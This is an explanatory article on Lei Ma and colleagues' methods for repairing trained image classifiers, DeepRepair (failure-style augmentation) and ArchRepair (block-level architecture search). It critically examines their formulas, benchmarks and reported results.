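# Lei Ma's work on repairing deep neural networks: DeepRepair and ArchRepair

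## What does it mean to repair a trained neural network?

Neural network repair is a field of software engineering research on changing a trained network so that it stops making a class of errors without losing what it already does correctly. Lei Ma, a software engineering researcher at the University of Tokyo and the University of Alberta, has proposed two repair methods with his colleagues, both for networks that classify images. DeepRepair (2020) retrains the network on images that imitate the look of those it misclassified. ArchRepair (2021) finds the weakest part of the network and redesigns it.

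Both methods address the same situation. A company trains a classifier on a fixed set of labelled photographs, most of them sharp and well lit, and installs it in, say, a car. The car's camera also produces images degraded by fog, motion blur and sensor noise. Researchers call such natural degradations corruptions, and a network that scored well on clean test images can do badly on them. The engineers discover the problem through failure cases, which are inputs that the network misclassifies, and they seldom have many. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Guided Mix for DNN Repairing*, describe the collected failures as a tiny portion of the training data. The repaired network must still handle similar images that nobody has collected yet.

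A deep neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to the sums and passes the results to the next layer. A unit that computes one such sum is a neuron. The first layer receives the pixels of an image, and the last produces a score for every class. Training starts from random weights. An algorithm runs labelled images through the network, computes a loss (a number that grows as the answers get worse) and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. Retraining means running this procedure again, usually on different data. Retraining that starts from the network's existing weights is called fine-tuning.

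Fine-tuning a network on its failure cases is the obvious repair, but it works poorly because the network overfits to those particular images without learning what they have in common. In *MODE* (2018), Shiqing Ma (not Lei Ma), Liu and colleagues compare this with a student who works the same problem repeatedly, memorises the answer and keeps the misconception. Ren and colleagues measured the effect. They degraded a set of test images, fine-tuned a network on 1,000 of the images it then misclassified, and tested it on failures they had held out. It classified 13.7% of them correctly. Adding all 50,000 original training images to the fine-tuning raised that only to 15.4%.

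### Faults in code and faults in weights

A fault in ordinary software has a specific location. A developer runs the program on an input that makes it fail, compares the intermediate values with the correct ones, traces the difference to a line or a missing function, and fixes the code. A trained network has no line of code for handling foggy images, because whatever it computes about them is spread over thousands or millions of weights that nobody wrote.

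Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, note that people introduce the faults in code, whereas a network's misbehaviour emerges from training and its developers expect some of it. They ask whether a misbehaving network contains a "fault" at all, and leave the question open. Researchers can test code repair tools on catalogues of known bugs with known causes, but no such catalogue can exist for misbehaviour whose causes nobody introduced. Sohn and colleagues therefore made their own faulty networks by stopping training early, and separately collected the errors that remained after full training.

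A trained network also has no equivalent of a small code edit with predictable effects. Retraining may or may not remove the error, and it can cause regressions, which are inputs that the network classified correctly before the repair and wrongly after it.

A trained network is the product of code that people write to define the layers, choose the loss function and run the training. That code can contain ordinary bugs, and a separate line of work repairs them. *Element-Based Automated DNN Repair with Fine-Tuned Masked Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool called MLM4DNN, which blanks out a suspicious element of the training code, such as the activation function, the optimiser or the learning rate, and has a language model fill in the gap. On a benchmark of 51 faulty programs, it produced patches equivalent in meaning to the known correct fix for 49% of them.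 Someone still has to retrain the network from scratch with the corrected code.

*A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes program repair, which modifies source code, from model repair, which adjusts weights. It defines model repair as taking a trained model and a set of its mispredictions and producing a changed model that gets those inputs right. The definition does not mention the inputs the model already handled, which the study measures separately. ArchRepair doesn't fit this division perfectly, since it also alters the network's design, which a person originally specified in code. The study still lists it under model repair, which seems right because ArchRepair begins with a trained network and its failures and does not look for a bug in the training program.

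### Locate, then minimise

Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ArchRepair*, write the existing methods as two steps. Let $W$ stand for all the weights of a network $\phi$, and $A$ for its architecture, that is, which operations it uses and how they connect. Let $D^{repair}$ be the repair set, the data that guides the repair, usually the training set plus some collected failure cases. The first step picks out the weights to change:

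$$W^* = \mathrm{Locator}(\phi_{(W,A)},\, D^{repair})$$

The second step looks for new values of those weights that make an objective $J$, normally the loss, as small as possible on the repair set:

$$\hat{W}^* = \arg\min_{W^*} J(\phi_{(W^*,A)},\, D^{repair})$$

If the locator returns every weight, the first step has no effect and repair becomes retraining, so any innovation has to be in the choice of data. If it returns only a few, the other weights stay frozen. Freezing weights, or adding images the network already gets right to the repair set, helps preserve the old behaviour but does not guarantee it. The architecture $A$ stays fixed in either case, which Qi and colleagues regard as the gap in earlier work. ArchRepair lets the second step change the architecture as well, within one block, a group of consecutive layers that forms a unit of the design.

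Arachne, the tool of Sohn and colleagues, follows the two steps most literally. It considers only the weights that feed the final layer. For each of them it computes how strongly the loss on the failing inputs responds to a change in the weight, and how much the weight contributes to the output (its value times the activity of the neuron behind it). It keeps the weights that no other weight beats on both counts. Then it searches for new values with particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate settings move through the space of possible values, each pulled towards the best setting it has found and the best that any candidate has found. The score of a candidate is

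$$\frac{f+1}{L_f+1} + \frac{c+1}{L_c+1}$$

where $f$ counts the failures now corrected and $L_f$ is the loss on all the failing inputs. The other two symbols refer to a sample of inputs that the network classified correctly before the repair: $c$ counts the correct answers that survive, and $L_c$ is the loss on that sample. The second term makes a candidate pay for regressions, at least on the sample. With this procedure Sohn and colleagues cut the commonest type of confusion in one image classifier by 27.5% without extra training data. They present such patches as a stopgap until engineers can retrain the network properly.

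MODE also locates a fault, but uses the result to choose training data. Shiqing Ma and colleagues argued that nobody can fix a network by editing individual weights, because people cannot interpret what the neurons represent. For a troublesome class, say the digit 5, the tool compares the neurons that matter when the network recognises a 5 correctly with those that matter when it mistakes another digit for a 5. It then selects more training images that strongly exercise the suspicious neurons, and retrains the network on them. In the terms of Qi and colleagues, MODE uses fault location to shape the repair set, not to choose which weights to change. In one trial, Ma and colleagues raised a network's accuracy on the digit 5 from 74% to as much as 94% in five minutes. They also tried training with 40,000 artificial images from each of 14 image generators, and none of the resulting networks reached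 83%.

*Apricot* (Zhang and Chan, 2019) adjusts every weight instead of searching for a faulty part. It trains several copies of the network on different subsets of the training data. When the original network misclassifies an image, Apricot moves each of the original's weights towards the average of the copies that got the image right, away from the copies that got it wrong, or both. It then trains the network as usual on the full training set and repeats the cycle. Accuracy rose by an average of 1.45% across five networks.

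Other researchers have focused on the training data. *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) introduced SENSEI, which uses a genetic search to pick the altered version of each training image most worth training on. Across 15 networks and five image collections, accuracy on altered images was on average 5.5% higher than with the best existing technique. The reasoning comes from program repair, where a program patched to pass a few tests may still be wrong elsewhere because the tests specify the desired behaviour incompletely. Gao and colleagues see the brittleness of neural networks as the same problem, with training images in place of tests.

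Of these methods, FSGMix, by Ren and colleagues, is the closest to Lei Ma's later work, and he is one of the paper's two corresponding authors. Unlike SENSEI, FSGMix starts from a record of failures from the field. For each failure, it learns a mixture of simple operations (rotation, contrast adjustment, inversion of bright pixels and their combinations) that would make the network classify the image correctly. It fits a probability distribution to these mixtures, draws new ones from it, applies them to the training images and fine-tunes the whole network on the result. On the held-out failures, where plain fine-tuning had reached 13.7%, FSGMix reached 26.9% using the failures alone and 27.2% with the training set added.

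AugMix, an existing method that mixes the same operations at random, without guidance from failures, reached 22.3% and 26.3%. The guidance therefore helped noticeably when only failures were available for training, and by less than a point otherwise. Nearly three quarters of the held-out failures stayed wrong either way.

Qi and colleagues compared ArchRepair with six other repair methods on the same two image collections. You and colleagues, whose team includes Jianjun Zhao, a co-author of both DeepRepair and ArchRepair, later ran the first large-scale study of such methods under a uniform set-up, with 16 of them. One of their networks classified 86.2% of 5,000 ordinary test images correctly, which leaves about 690 errors. Converted into images, their averages come to this:

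| Method | Errors corrected | Regressions | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apricot | about 254 | about 268 | 227 hours |
| Arachne | about 37 | about 37 | 19 minutes |
| FSGMix | about 2 | fewer than 1 | 13 minutes |

Apricot corrected more than a third of the errors but introduced slightly more than it corrected. Arachne, in a later version with a different search algorithm, introduced about as many as it corrected. FSGMix's near-zero result counts less against it than it seems to, because the method learns from how failing images have been degraded, and the errors here were on clean photographs, which give it little to learn from. The first two rows show that counting corrected failures is not enough to judge a repair.

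The tools also reflect different views on whether it makes sense to locate a fault in a network. Ren and colleagues argued in 2020 that it often does not, because in a network with many shortcuts between layers, a faulty weight's influence spreads so widely that searching for it is futile. DeepRepair, from the same year and largely the same group, therefore retrains the whole network. ArchRepair, which Ma also co-wrote, returned to locating faults a year later, but at the level of a block of layers.

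### Lei Ma and machine learning system engineering

Ma worked on software testing before he turned to repair. One of his early papers, from 2015, used program analysis to guide random testing of ordinary programs and won a distinguished paper award from the software engineering society ACM SIGSOFT. In 2018 he and his colleagues won the same award for DeepGauge, a set of criteria for judging how thoroughly test inputs exercise a network's neurons and layers. *DeepHunter* (2019), also a joint paper, uses such criteria to generate tests. The tool repeatedly alters existing inputs and keeps the variants that produce new neuron activity. In one experiment on a network compressed for different hardware, it found four times as many defects as a rival tool.

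Tests of this kind find failure cases but don't show what to do with them. Ma has published repeatedly on that question since 2020. Besides the work on FSGMix, DeepRepair and ArchRepair, he co-wrote papers on a repair method for recurrent networks, which process sequences, and on another that searches for a sturdier architecture. He did all of this work with collaborators. Bing Yu is the first author of DeepRepair, and Hua Qi and Zhijie Wang contributed equally to ArchRepair, for which Ma is one of two corresponding authors. Ma worked at Kyushu University when DeepRepair appeared and moved to the University of Alberta in April 2021. According to the University of Tokyo, he has held his post there since April 2023 and works at Alberta part time.

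According to its *Research* page, his group, Momentum Lab, pursues this programme because it believes the AI community's foundational research will not be enough to make intelligent software trustworthy. It wants software engineers, control engineers and others to join in a new discipline, which it calls "Machine Learning System Engineering". In his entry for the self-driving software project Autoware, *Creating a quality assurance methodology to ensure trustworthiness*, Ma describes the work as testing, analysis and repair "from unit level to system level". Here a unit is a single model, and the system is the car or robot around it. DeepRepair and ArchRepair work at the unit level. More recently he has extended the agenda to language models, and the University of Tokyo introduces him under the heading "Trustworthy Assurance of AI Systems in the LLM Era".

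### The corruption benchmark

DeepRepair and ArchRepair both use CIFAR-10 as a test bed. It is a standard collection of small colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as aeroplanes, cats and ships, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. A network's clean accuracy is the share of the original, undegraded test images that it classifies correctly.

Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released the corrupted version, CIFAR-10-C, in 2019. They used software to apply 15 corruptions to the test images: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, changes in brightness, changes in contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each corruption is applied at five severities, so each yields 50,000 images, for a total of 750,000. In the DeepRepair and ArchRepair papers, robustness means accuracy on these images. In work by You and colleagues,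 it means resistance to tiny changes that an attacker computes on purpose. A network can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other.

Because the corruptions are artificial, every degraded image has a clean original with a known label, and experimenters can produce as many failure cases of one kind as they like. Engineers with a camera in real fog have neither advantage. The fog in CIFAR-10-C is also computed and added to a finished photograph, whereas real fog hides distant objects more than near ones.

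## How does DeepRepair learn from a small set of failures?

When a network misclassifies photographs because of fog, fine-tuning it on a thousand of them lets it memorise their subjects as well as the fog. *DeepRepair* (Yu, Qi and colleagues, 2020) instead copies the fog onto ordinary training images using style transfer, which redraws one image with the visual appearance of another while keeping its content. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 labelled training images, so a few foggy failures can produce many foggy images with known labels.

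### Turning failures into image operations

DeepRepair starts with 1,000 failure cases. Redrawing every training image in the style of every failure would take 50 million style transfers, so it has to select which failures to use as references. It first sorts the failures into five groups with k-means clustering, which places five centres among the images, assigns each image to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps. It then picks a failure from a group and redraws a training image in that failure's style.

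Yu and colleagues want typical failures to serve as references more often than odd ones, so they make an image's chance of selection depend on its distance from the centre of its group. The formula printed in the preprint, however, seems to favour typical failures only slightly. In a group of 200 images, the average size here, the weights are almost equal, so an image at the edge has nearly the same chance as one at the centre. The weights also do not sum to one, as probabilities must, so a programmer would have to rescale them. The team's code may use a different formula. If it uses the printed one, clustering matters mainly because it spreads the references over all five groups.

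The groups also have fewer differences to separate than the method's description suggests, because in the experiments the 1,000 failures used for each repair all have the same type of corruption, such as fog or noise. They still differ in severity, colour and subject.

### One dog, three chains

The preprint illustrates the next step with a training photograph of a dog and three reference images that the network misclassified: one too bright, one low in contrast and one foggy. With the foggy reference, style transfer makes the dog photograph look foggy without changing the dog or its pose. The new image keeps the label "dog", whatever the reference showed.

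DeepRepair feeds the style operations into AugMix, a rival scheme to FSGMix for mixing altered images, rather than training on this picture directly. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *AugMix* to help networks withstand corruptions absent from their training data. DeepRepair's version has nine ordinary operations. Four change colours or brightness: autocontrast, equalize, posterize (which reduces the number of colour levels) and solarize (which inverts bright pixels). The other five rotate the image, or shear or shift it along either axis.

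For each training image, the program builds three chains of operations. It draws three operations for a chain and then keeps the first alone, the first two, or all three, with equal chance. Each chain starts from the original image $x$ and produces an altered version $c_i(x)$. The program averages the three versions with random weights $w_i$ that sum to one, and blends the result with the original in a random proportion $m$:

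$$\tilde{x} = m\,x + (1-m)\sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i\,c_i(x)$$

Hendrycks and colleagues found that applying many operations in a row quickly degrades an image until it no longer resembles a real photograph. Averaging the results of several short chains of operations gives as much variety with less damage.

Suppose the dog's first chain applies the foggy style and then a rotation, while the other two only shear and posterize. If the foggy chain has a weight of 0.5 and the original makes up 40% of the blend, the foggy dog contributes 30% of the final picture. Over many draws, any one chain contributes a sixth on average, so the network mostly trains on images with diluted fog.

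Only the first operation in a chain may be a style transfer. Since every chain keeps its first operation, any style the program samples always takes effect, and the later operations then vary the foggy dog as they would any photograph. The rule also limits computing time, because style transfer is much slower than a rotation and each chain can include it at most once. Yu and colleagues also allow the first operation to be an ordinary one, so that the network does not overfit to the look of the collected failures.

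### Rewarding the same answer

The program makes two altered copies of each training image in this way, and the network classifies all three pictures. Let $p$ be its predicted probabilities for the original, $p_1$ and $p_2$ those for the copies, and $y$ the correct label. Retraining lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(p, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}(p;\,p_1;\,p_2)$$

The first term is the cross-entropy, which grows as the network gives the correct class a lower probability. It looks only at the original image. The second term is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far the three predictions disagree, and the constant $\lambda$ sets its importance. To compute it, take the average prediction $M = (p + p_1 + p_2)/3$ and then

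$$\mathrm{JS} = \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathrm{KL}[p\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_1\,\|\,M] + \mathrm{KL}[p_2\,\|\,M]\big)$$

where $\mathrm{KL}[q\,\|\,M] = \sum_k q_k \log(q_k/M_k)$ adds up, over the classes $k$, how much a prediction $q$ departs from the average.

Suppose the network gives the original photograph a 90% chance of being a dog and a 10% chance of being a cat. It gives one copy 30% for dog and 70% for cat, and the other 60% and 40%. The average is 60% for dog and 40% for cat, and the divergence is about 0.14. It would be zero if all three predictions agreed. The network can lower the loss by predicting "dog" for the foggy copy as confidently as for the original, and the cross-entropy term stops it from reaching agreement by predicting "cat" for all three.

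Most of this method works without using failures. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a WideResNet, one of the designs that DeepRepair later repaired, and tested it on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Its average error was 26.9% with ordinary training, 17.0% with random chains, 13.1% when the chains were also mixed, and 11.2% when the Jensen-Shannon term was added. They deliberately left out of training any operations that resemble the test corruptions, such as changes in brightness and contrast.

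Combining AugMix with style transfer was not new either. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Hendrycks and colleagues combined AugMix with training images redrawn in other styles. This lowered the normalised corruption error from 68.4% to 64.9% but raised the error on clean images from 22.4% to 25.2%. DeepRepair adds the idea of taking the styles from the failures, and the fair test of that idea is whether it beats AugMix.

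### A score that starts at zero

Yu and colleagues ran the test on three networks trained on CIFAR-10. AllConvNet is a plain stack of convolutional layers, DenseNet passes each layer's output to many later layers, and WideResNet has wide layers with shortcuts around them. They repaired each network separately for each of the 15 corruptions, making 45 repairs in all. For each repair, they ran the network on the 50,000 images with that corruption, collected the ones it misclassified, picked 1,000 of those at random to guide the repair, and held out the rest. A method's score is the share of held-out failures that the repaired network classifies correctly.

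For example, the original WideResNet misclassified 24,026 of the 50,000 images with Gaussian noise. DeepRepair used 1,000 of these failures as guides and was tested on the other 23,026. It corrected 67.80% of them, or about 15,612, and left about 7,414 wrong.

The original network scores 0% on this test because the test consists of images it got wrong. This makes the scores look more dramatic than a gain in ordinary accuracy would. The abstract of the 2021 journal version of *DeepRepair* reports "62.88% accuracy enhancements" on average for the three networks, which equals the mean of the preprint's 45 scores on held-out failures. The original WideResNet already classified 52% of the noisy images correctly, so its accuracy on them could have risen by at most 48 points. Random guessing among the ten classes would score about 10% on held-out failures, so 10% is a more sensible baseline than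 zero.

The score also leaves out the 25,974 noisy images that WideResNet classified correctly before the repair. It would be 67.80% whether the repaired network still got all of them right or now got 15,612 of them wrong. The first result would be a large improvement, but the second would be no net gain on noisy images, because the repair would have broken as many answers as it fixed.

Each photograph appears at five severities, so the same photograph can be a guide at one severity and a held-out failure at another. This overlap probably helps DeepRepair little, because DeepRepair borrows only the look of its guides, but it could help the rival methods that train on the guides directly.

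### DeepRepair against AugMix

The preprint compares DeepRepair with six other methods. Four are general ways of altering training images: AugMix, Cutout (which blanks out a patch), CutMix (which pastes in a patch from another image) and Mixup (which averages two images). The authors fine-tuned the networks with each of these on the training set plus the 1,000 guiding failures. The other two, SENSEI and FSGMix, are repair methods that were also given the failures.

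AugMix is the only serious competitor. Averaged over the 45 repairs, DeepRepair scored 62.9% and AugMix 55.1%, while Cutout reached 17% and SENSEI and FSGMix about 13%, barely better than random guessing. The result for FSGMix is hard to square with the earlier test by Ren and colleagues, in which it finished slightly ahead of AugMix. DeepRepair's large margins over the other repair methods therefore deserve less weight than its margin over AugMix, which varies a great deal with the network:

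| Network | DeepRepair, mean score | AugMix, mean score | Corruptions on which DeepRepair leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConvNet | 55.2% | 38.6% | 15 of 15 |
| DenseNet | 63.7% | 56.9% | 14 of 15 |
| WideResNet | 69.8% | 69.7% | 6 of 15 |

DeepRepair beat AugMix by a wide margin on AllConvNet, correcting 55.19% of the held-out failures for Gaussian noise against AugMix's 36.19%, and 61.32% against 32.40% for shot noise. On DenseNet, AugMix did better only on pixelated images. On WideResNet, AugMix did better on nine corruptions. Some of those margins were a fraction of a percentage point, but it led by five points on contrast (69.70% against 64.54%) and by more than four on defocus blur.

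Yu and colleagues nevertheless write that their method shows significant advantages over all the baselines on all three networks. They concede that AugMix does slightly better on several corruptions for WideResNet, but they include snow and pixelation among these, although DeepRepair scores higher on both in their own table. They suggest that AugMix is better suited to elaborately designed networks, while DeepRepair works consistently on all three. The journal abstract contains a narrower claim of higher performance on "the most failure patterns". It also adds two recurrent networks, with an average score of 39.02%.

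The pattern may instead reflect a weak AugMix baseline on AllConvNet. When Hendrycks and colleagues, who designed AugMix, used it to train an AllConvNet from scratch, the average error on the corrupted images was 15.0%, against 30.8% with ordinary training. For the error to fall that far, at least 51% of the original failures must have become correct answers, and more if any correct answers became wrong. The original AllConvNet in the DeepRepair experiments had nearly the same error, 30.7%, yet fine-tuning with AugMix corrected only 39% of its held-out failures, while DeepRepair corrected 56%. Against AugMix as its designers ran it, DeepRepair's lead would shrink from 17 points to five or less.

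The same calculation for DenseNet gives at least 59%, close to the AugMix baseline's 57%, so DeepRepair's lead of about seven points on that network looks more reliable. An engineer with a deployed network may still prefer fine-tuning to training from scratch because it takes less computation. But the comparison makes the AllConvNet results the weakest evidence for learning from failures, even though DeepRepair's margins are largest on that network.

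### What the clusters add

To test whether clustering helps, Yu and colleagues repeated all 45 repairs with references drawn at random from the 1,000 failures. The clustered version did better in 33 cases and worse in 12. Its average score was 62.9%, against 60.8% without clusters.

Two cases account for more than a third of that difference. Clustering raised the score from 50.80% to 69.44% on WideResNet with shot noise, and from 43.93% to 61.51% on DenseNet with Gaussian noise. The median gain was only about one point, and clustering lowered the score on DenseNet with pixelated images from 65.87% to 60.32%.

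The two big gains look more like bad runs of the unclustered version than a benefit of clustering. Without clusters, WideResNet scored 62.72% on Gaussian noise and 65.61% on impulse noise, and nothing obvious makes shot noise so much harder. The table gives one score per case and no measure of variation between runs, so a difference of a point or two could easily be chance. The count of 33 out of 45 still suggests a real but modest benefit, which fits a sampling formula that barely distinguishes the centre of a cluster from its edge.

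Style transfer contributes more than clustering. Even without clustering, DeepRepair beat AugMix by almost six points on average. But on WideResNet it scored 66.7% without clustering, three points below AugMix, and adding clustering only brought it level with AugMix.

### A test with 100 failures

Fang, Li and colleagues, a separate team from Nanjing University and the technology company Huawei, later tested DeepRepair against their own repair method in *PatchNAS* (2023). They used the same three network designs and 15 corruptions as the DeepRepair paper, but allowed only 100 failures per repair and ran every experiment three times. DeepRepair's average score was between 31% and 32% on each network, and AugMix's was between 24% and 26%. DeepRepair beat AugMix on 12 corruptions for AllConvNet, 13 for DenseNet and 14 for WideResNet, where the two had tied in the DeepRepair paper. Fang and colleagues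 had an interest in showing that PatchNAS beats DeepRepair, which it did on average, but no obvious reason to favour DeepRepair over AugMix. Their results are the best evidence that the look of the failures carries useful information, and that 100 failures are enough to learn some of it.

DeepRepair's scores were about half as high as in the preprint, but this does not show that it needs 1,000 failures. AugMix's scores fell by even more, although it relies far less on the failures, so the two set-ups must differ in some other way. On pixelated images, DeepRepair did worse than AugMix on all three networks, scoring 15.26% to AugMix's 39.01% on DenseNet.

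Fang and colleagues also tried repairs using failures from two, three, four or all 15 corruptions at once. DeepRepair's advantage over AugMix then largely disappeared. It scored higher in five of the 12 comparisons, including none of the four on AllConvNet. Sorting the failures into clusters ought to help most with such mixtures, which are what engineers will usually have when they collect failures from a camera on the road.

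## How does ArchRepair choose and rebuild part of a network?

Unlike DeepRepair, ArchRepair leaves the training images as they are, adds 1,000 failure cases to them, and changes the design of one block.

### The case for blocks

Qi and colleagues worked mainly with ResNets, image classifiers whose names include their number of layers. Most of these layers are convolutional, meaning they slide small grids of weights across the image to pick out local patterns. The output of each grid is a channel. The researchers divide each ResNet into four blocks, which range in size from four convolutional layers in ResNet-18 to 69 in the largest block of ResNet-101.

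The ArchRepair paper proposes repairing a whole block because changing the weights of a single layer ignores how that layer works with its neighbours, and retraining the entire network is slow.

They tried this out in a pilot study that changed only weights. They used 100 failures to find the neuron, layer or block with the largest gradient, which measures how strongly the loss responds to a small change. They then retrained that part alone for 100 epochs, or passes through the training images, and compared the result with retraining everything. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they report these averages over five runs:

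| Part retrained | Clean accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.00% | – |
| One neuron | 85.18% | 11 minutes |
| One layer | 85.16% | 10 minutes |
| One block | 85.19% | 13 minutes |
| Whole network | 85.73% | 24 minutes |

On the 10,000 test images, retraining a block gained 19 correct answers, one more than retraining a single neuron. No other block-level result was better. Retraining the whole network gained two points on ResNet-101 but lost 0.4 points on ResNet-50.

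Qi and colleagues nevertheless call the block-level improvement "impressive". They also write that retraining a block took less than 500 seconds longer than retraining a neuron or a layer on all three ResNets, but in their table the gap between layer and block on ResNet-101 is 2,161 seconds. The pilot study shows that retraining a block is faster than retraining the whole network, but it gives almost no reason to think that a block is a good target for improving accuracy. If ArchRepair improves accuracy much more than the pilot did, the cause must be something the pilot lacked, such as a better choice of block, failures in the repair set or the new design.

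### Scoring the neurons

ArchRepair combines two older ways of locating a fault. The first comes from software debugging, where a line of code is suspicious if failing tests run it more often than passing tests do. In a network, this method compares how often each neuron is active on misclassified and correctly classified images, which requires many test images. The second looks for large gradients on misclassified images. It needs few images but doesn't use the ones the network classifies correctly.

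The program starts with the activity counts. For neuron $j$, let $N_{am}$ and $N_{nm}$ be the numbers of misclassified images on which it is active and inactive, and $N_{ac}$ and $N_{nc}$ the same numbers for correctly classified images. The neuron's suspiciousness score, which says how strongly its activity is associated with wrong answers, follows a debugging formula known as Tarantula:

$$s_j = \frac{N_{am}/(N_{am}+N_{nm})}{N_{am}/(N_{am}+N_{nm}) + N_{ac}/(N_{ac}+N_{nc})}$$

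One neuron in the paper's example is active on 13 of 100 misclassified images (13%) and 9 of 122 correctly classified ones (7.4%). Its score is 0.13/(0.13 + 0.074), or about 0.64. A neuron that is active equally often on both kinds of image scores 0.5.

The formula does not account for how often a neuron is active overall. A neuron that is active for one misclassified image and no others scores 1, the maximum. Chance can therefore have a large effect with few images, and Qi and colleagues found that the number of suspicious neurons in each block varied a lot with the number of test images.

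To steady the scores, they bring in the gradients. Let $g_j$ be the neuron's average gradient over the failures. Averaging these values within each block, and then across the blocks, gives $\bar{G}$. The adjusted score is

$$\hat{s}_j = \frac{|g_j-\bar{G}|}{\max_k |g_k-\bar{G}|}\; s_j$$

The stated aim is to lower the score of neurons with relatively small gradients, since changing them would do little to reduce the loss. The absolute value in the formula works against this aim. Suppose the average gradient is 0.005 and the neuron furthest from it has a gradient of 0.015. That neuron keeps its full score, while the score of a neuron with an average gradient drops to zero. Yet a neuron with a gradient of zero keeps half its score, although a small change to it would barely affect the loss. The formula would make sense if gradients could be negative and averaged about zero, but the paper plots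 the block averages on a scale from zero to 0.015, which suggests that the authors used the gradients' magnitudes.

The program then sets a threshold on the adjusted scores, for example to select the top 50 neurons, and chooses the block with the most selected neurons. It does not account for the block's size. If each channel counts as one neuron, the fourth block of ResNet-18 has eight times as many neurons as the first, so it has a much better chance of being chosen.

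### Does the chosen block give the best repair?

Qi and colleagues checked the choice by rebuilding every block in turn. They did this for two networks on CIFAR-10 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder collection with 100,000 training images. The table gives clean accuracy after each repair, followed by how many of the 50 or so most suspicious neurons lay in that block:

| Block rebuilt | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet |
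|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.00% | 45.15% | 85.17% | 46.27% |
| Block 1 | 85.37% (8) | 46.11% (4) | 82.12% (4) | 45.83% (0) |
| Block 2 | 86.38% (1) | 46.29% (2) | 84.31% (8) | 46.55% (0) |
| Block 3 | 85.09% (17) | 47.13% (4) | 89.58% (42) | 47.82% (48) |
| Block 4 | 88.29% (24) | 47.35% (40) | 87.25% (0) | 46.27% (0) |

The block with the most suspicious neurons gave the best repair in all four cases. Each network had the same winning block on both image collections, so the four cases are closer to two independent trials. Random choices would find the best block in both trials once in 16 attempts, compared with once in 256 if all four cases were independent. The margin over the second-best block was between 1.3 and 2.3 points in three cases and only 0.2 in the fourth.

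The gradient adjustment seems to help in practice, even though something is wrong with its formula. On ResNet-18, the unadjusted scores would have selected block 1. Repairing that block would have gained 0.4 points on CIFAR-10, compared with 3.3 for the block chosen with the adjustment. Size alone doesn't explain the choice, because blocks 3 and 4 of ResNet-50 have the same number of channels, yet almost all the suspicious neurons were in block 3.

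Among blocks other than the one with the most suspicious neurons, the count is a poor guide to which block is worth repairing. On ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10, repairing block 3 gave the worst result even though it had the second-highest count, while repairing block 2, which had only one suspicious neuron, gave the second-best. Block 4 of ResNet-50 had none, but rebuilding it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by two points.

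Rebuilding the wrong block can also make the network less accurate. On CIFAR-10, rebuilding block 1 of ResNet-50 cut accuracy to 82.1%, three points below the unrepaired network. PatchNAS, a rival method from Fang and colleagues, instead freezes the original network and searches for a small extra network to handle the failures.

The test measured only clean accuracy and did not compare, say, failures on foggy images with failures on noisy ones, so it does not show whether the program finds the fault behind a particular kind of failure. *Replication package*, a page on ArchRepair's project website, describes localisation and repair as separate programs, and the user enters the name of the block to rebuild. Its example for ResNet-18 uses block 4, with instructions to keep that setting for all 15 corruptions. Rebuilding block 4 may simply help ResNet-18 the most, whatever the kind of failure.

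### Searching for a new design

ArchRepair redesigns the chosen block by architecture search, which means choosing a network's operations and connections by optimisation instead of by hand. It first redraws the block as a graph. Each node is an intermediate result, and each edge is an operation that takes one result and contributes to a later one. A block with $K$ operations in a row becomes a graph with $K+1$ nodes, in which every node can receive input from all the earlier ones:

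$$X^j = \sum_{i<j} e_{(i,j)}(X^i)$$

Here $X^j$ is the result at node $j$, and $e_{(i,j)}$ is the operation on the edge from node $i$. A block of four operations has five nodes and ten possible edges, and the original chain uses four of them.

ArchRepair chooses one of six operations for each edge. "None" removes the connection, and "skip" passes the input on unchanged. Average pooling replaces each value with the mean of its neighbourhood, and max pooling replaces it with the largest value there. A separable convolution filters each channel separately before combining them. A dilated convolution spaces its weights apart to cover a wider area. With six choices for each of ten edges, this small block has about 60 million possible designs.

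No program could train and compare them all, so the search begins with every edge as a mixture of the six operations:

$$e_{(i,j)}(X^i) = \sum_{o} \frac{\exp(\alpha^{o}_{(i,j)})}{\sum_{o'} \exp(\alpha^{o'}_{(i,j)})}\; o(X^i)$$

Each operation $o$ has an adjustable number $\alpha$ that determines its share of the mixture. If one operation has $\alpha = 2$ and the other five have $\alpha = 0$, the first makes up about 60% of the mixture and the others 8% each. These shares change smoothly as $\alpha$ changes, so the program can improve the design with the same gradient methods it uses for weights. This is called differentiable architecture search, or DARTS.

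The program alternates between adjusting the block's weights to lower the loss on one part of the repair set and adjusting the $\alpha$ values to lower the loss on another part. Using separate images for the $\alpha$ values makes the program less likely to choose a design that merely memorises the training images. At the end, the program keeps the operation with the largest $\alpha$ on each edge and discards the rest. It then retrains the block's weights, because they had adapted to the mixture of operations.

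Running six operations on every edge takes a lot of memory and time. Qi and colleagues therefore use *PC-DARTS*, a version of DARTS that applies the operations to only some of the channels and lets the others bypass them.

Qi and colleagues write that the original ResNet block is a special case of this search space, so the search can start from the block's existing design and weights. It is unclear how this works, because ResNet blocks consist of ordinary convolutions, which are not among the six operations. A dilated convolution with no gaps between its weights would be equivalent, but they do not say that the program allows this. The commands in the *Replication package* run compiled files, and the instructions do not explain how the program carries over the original convolutions.

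If the program cannot represent the old convolutions, it replaces a trained block with one that must be trained again to do most of what the old one did. That would help explain the three-point loss on ResNet-50, since a search that started from the original block could have kept that block.

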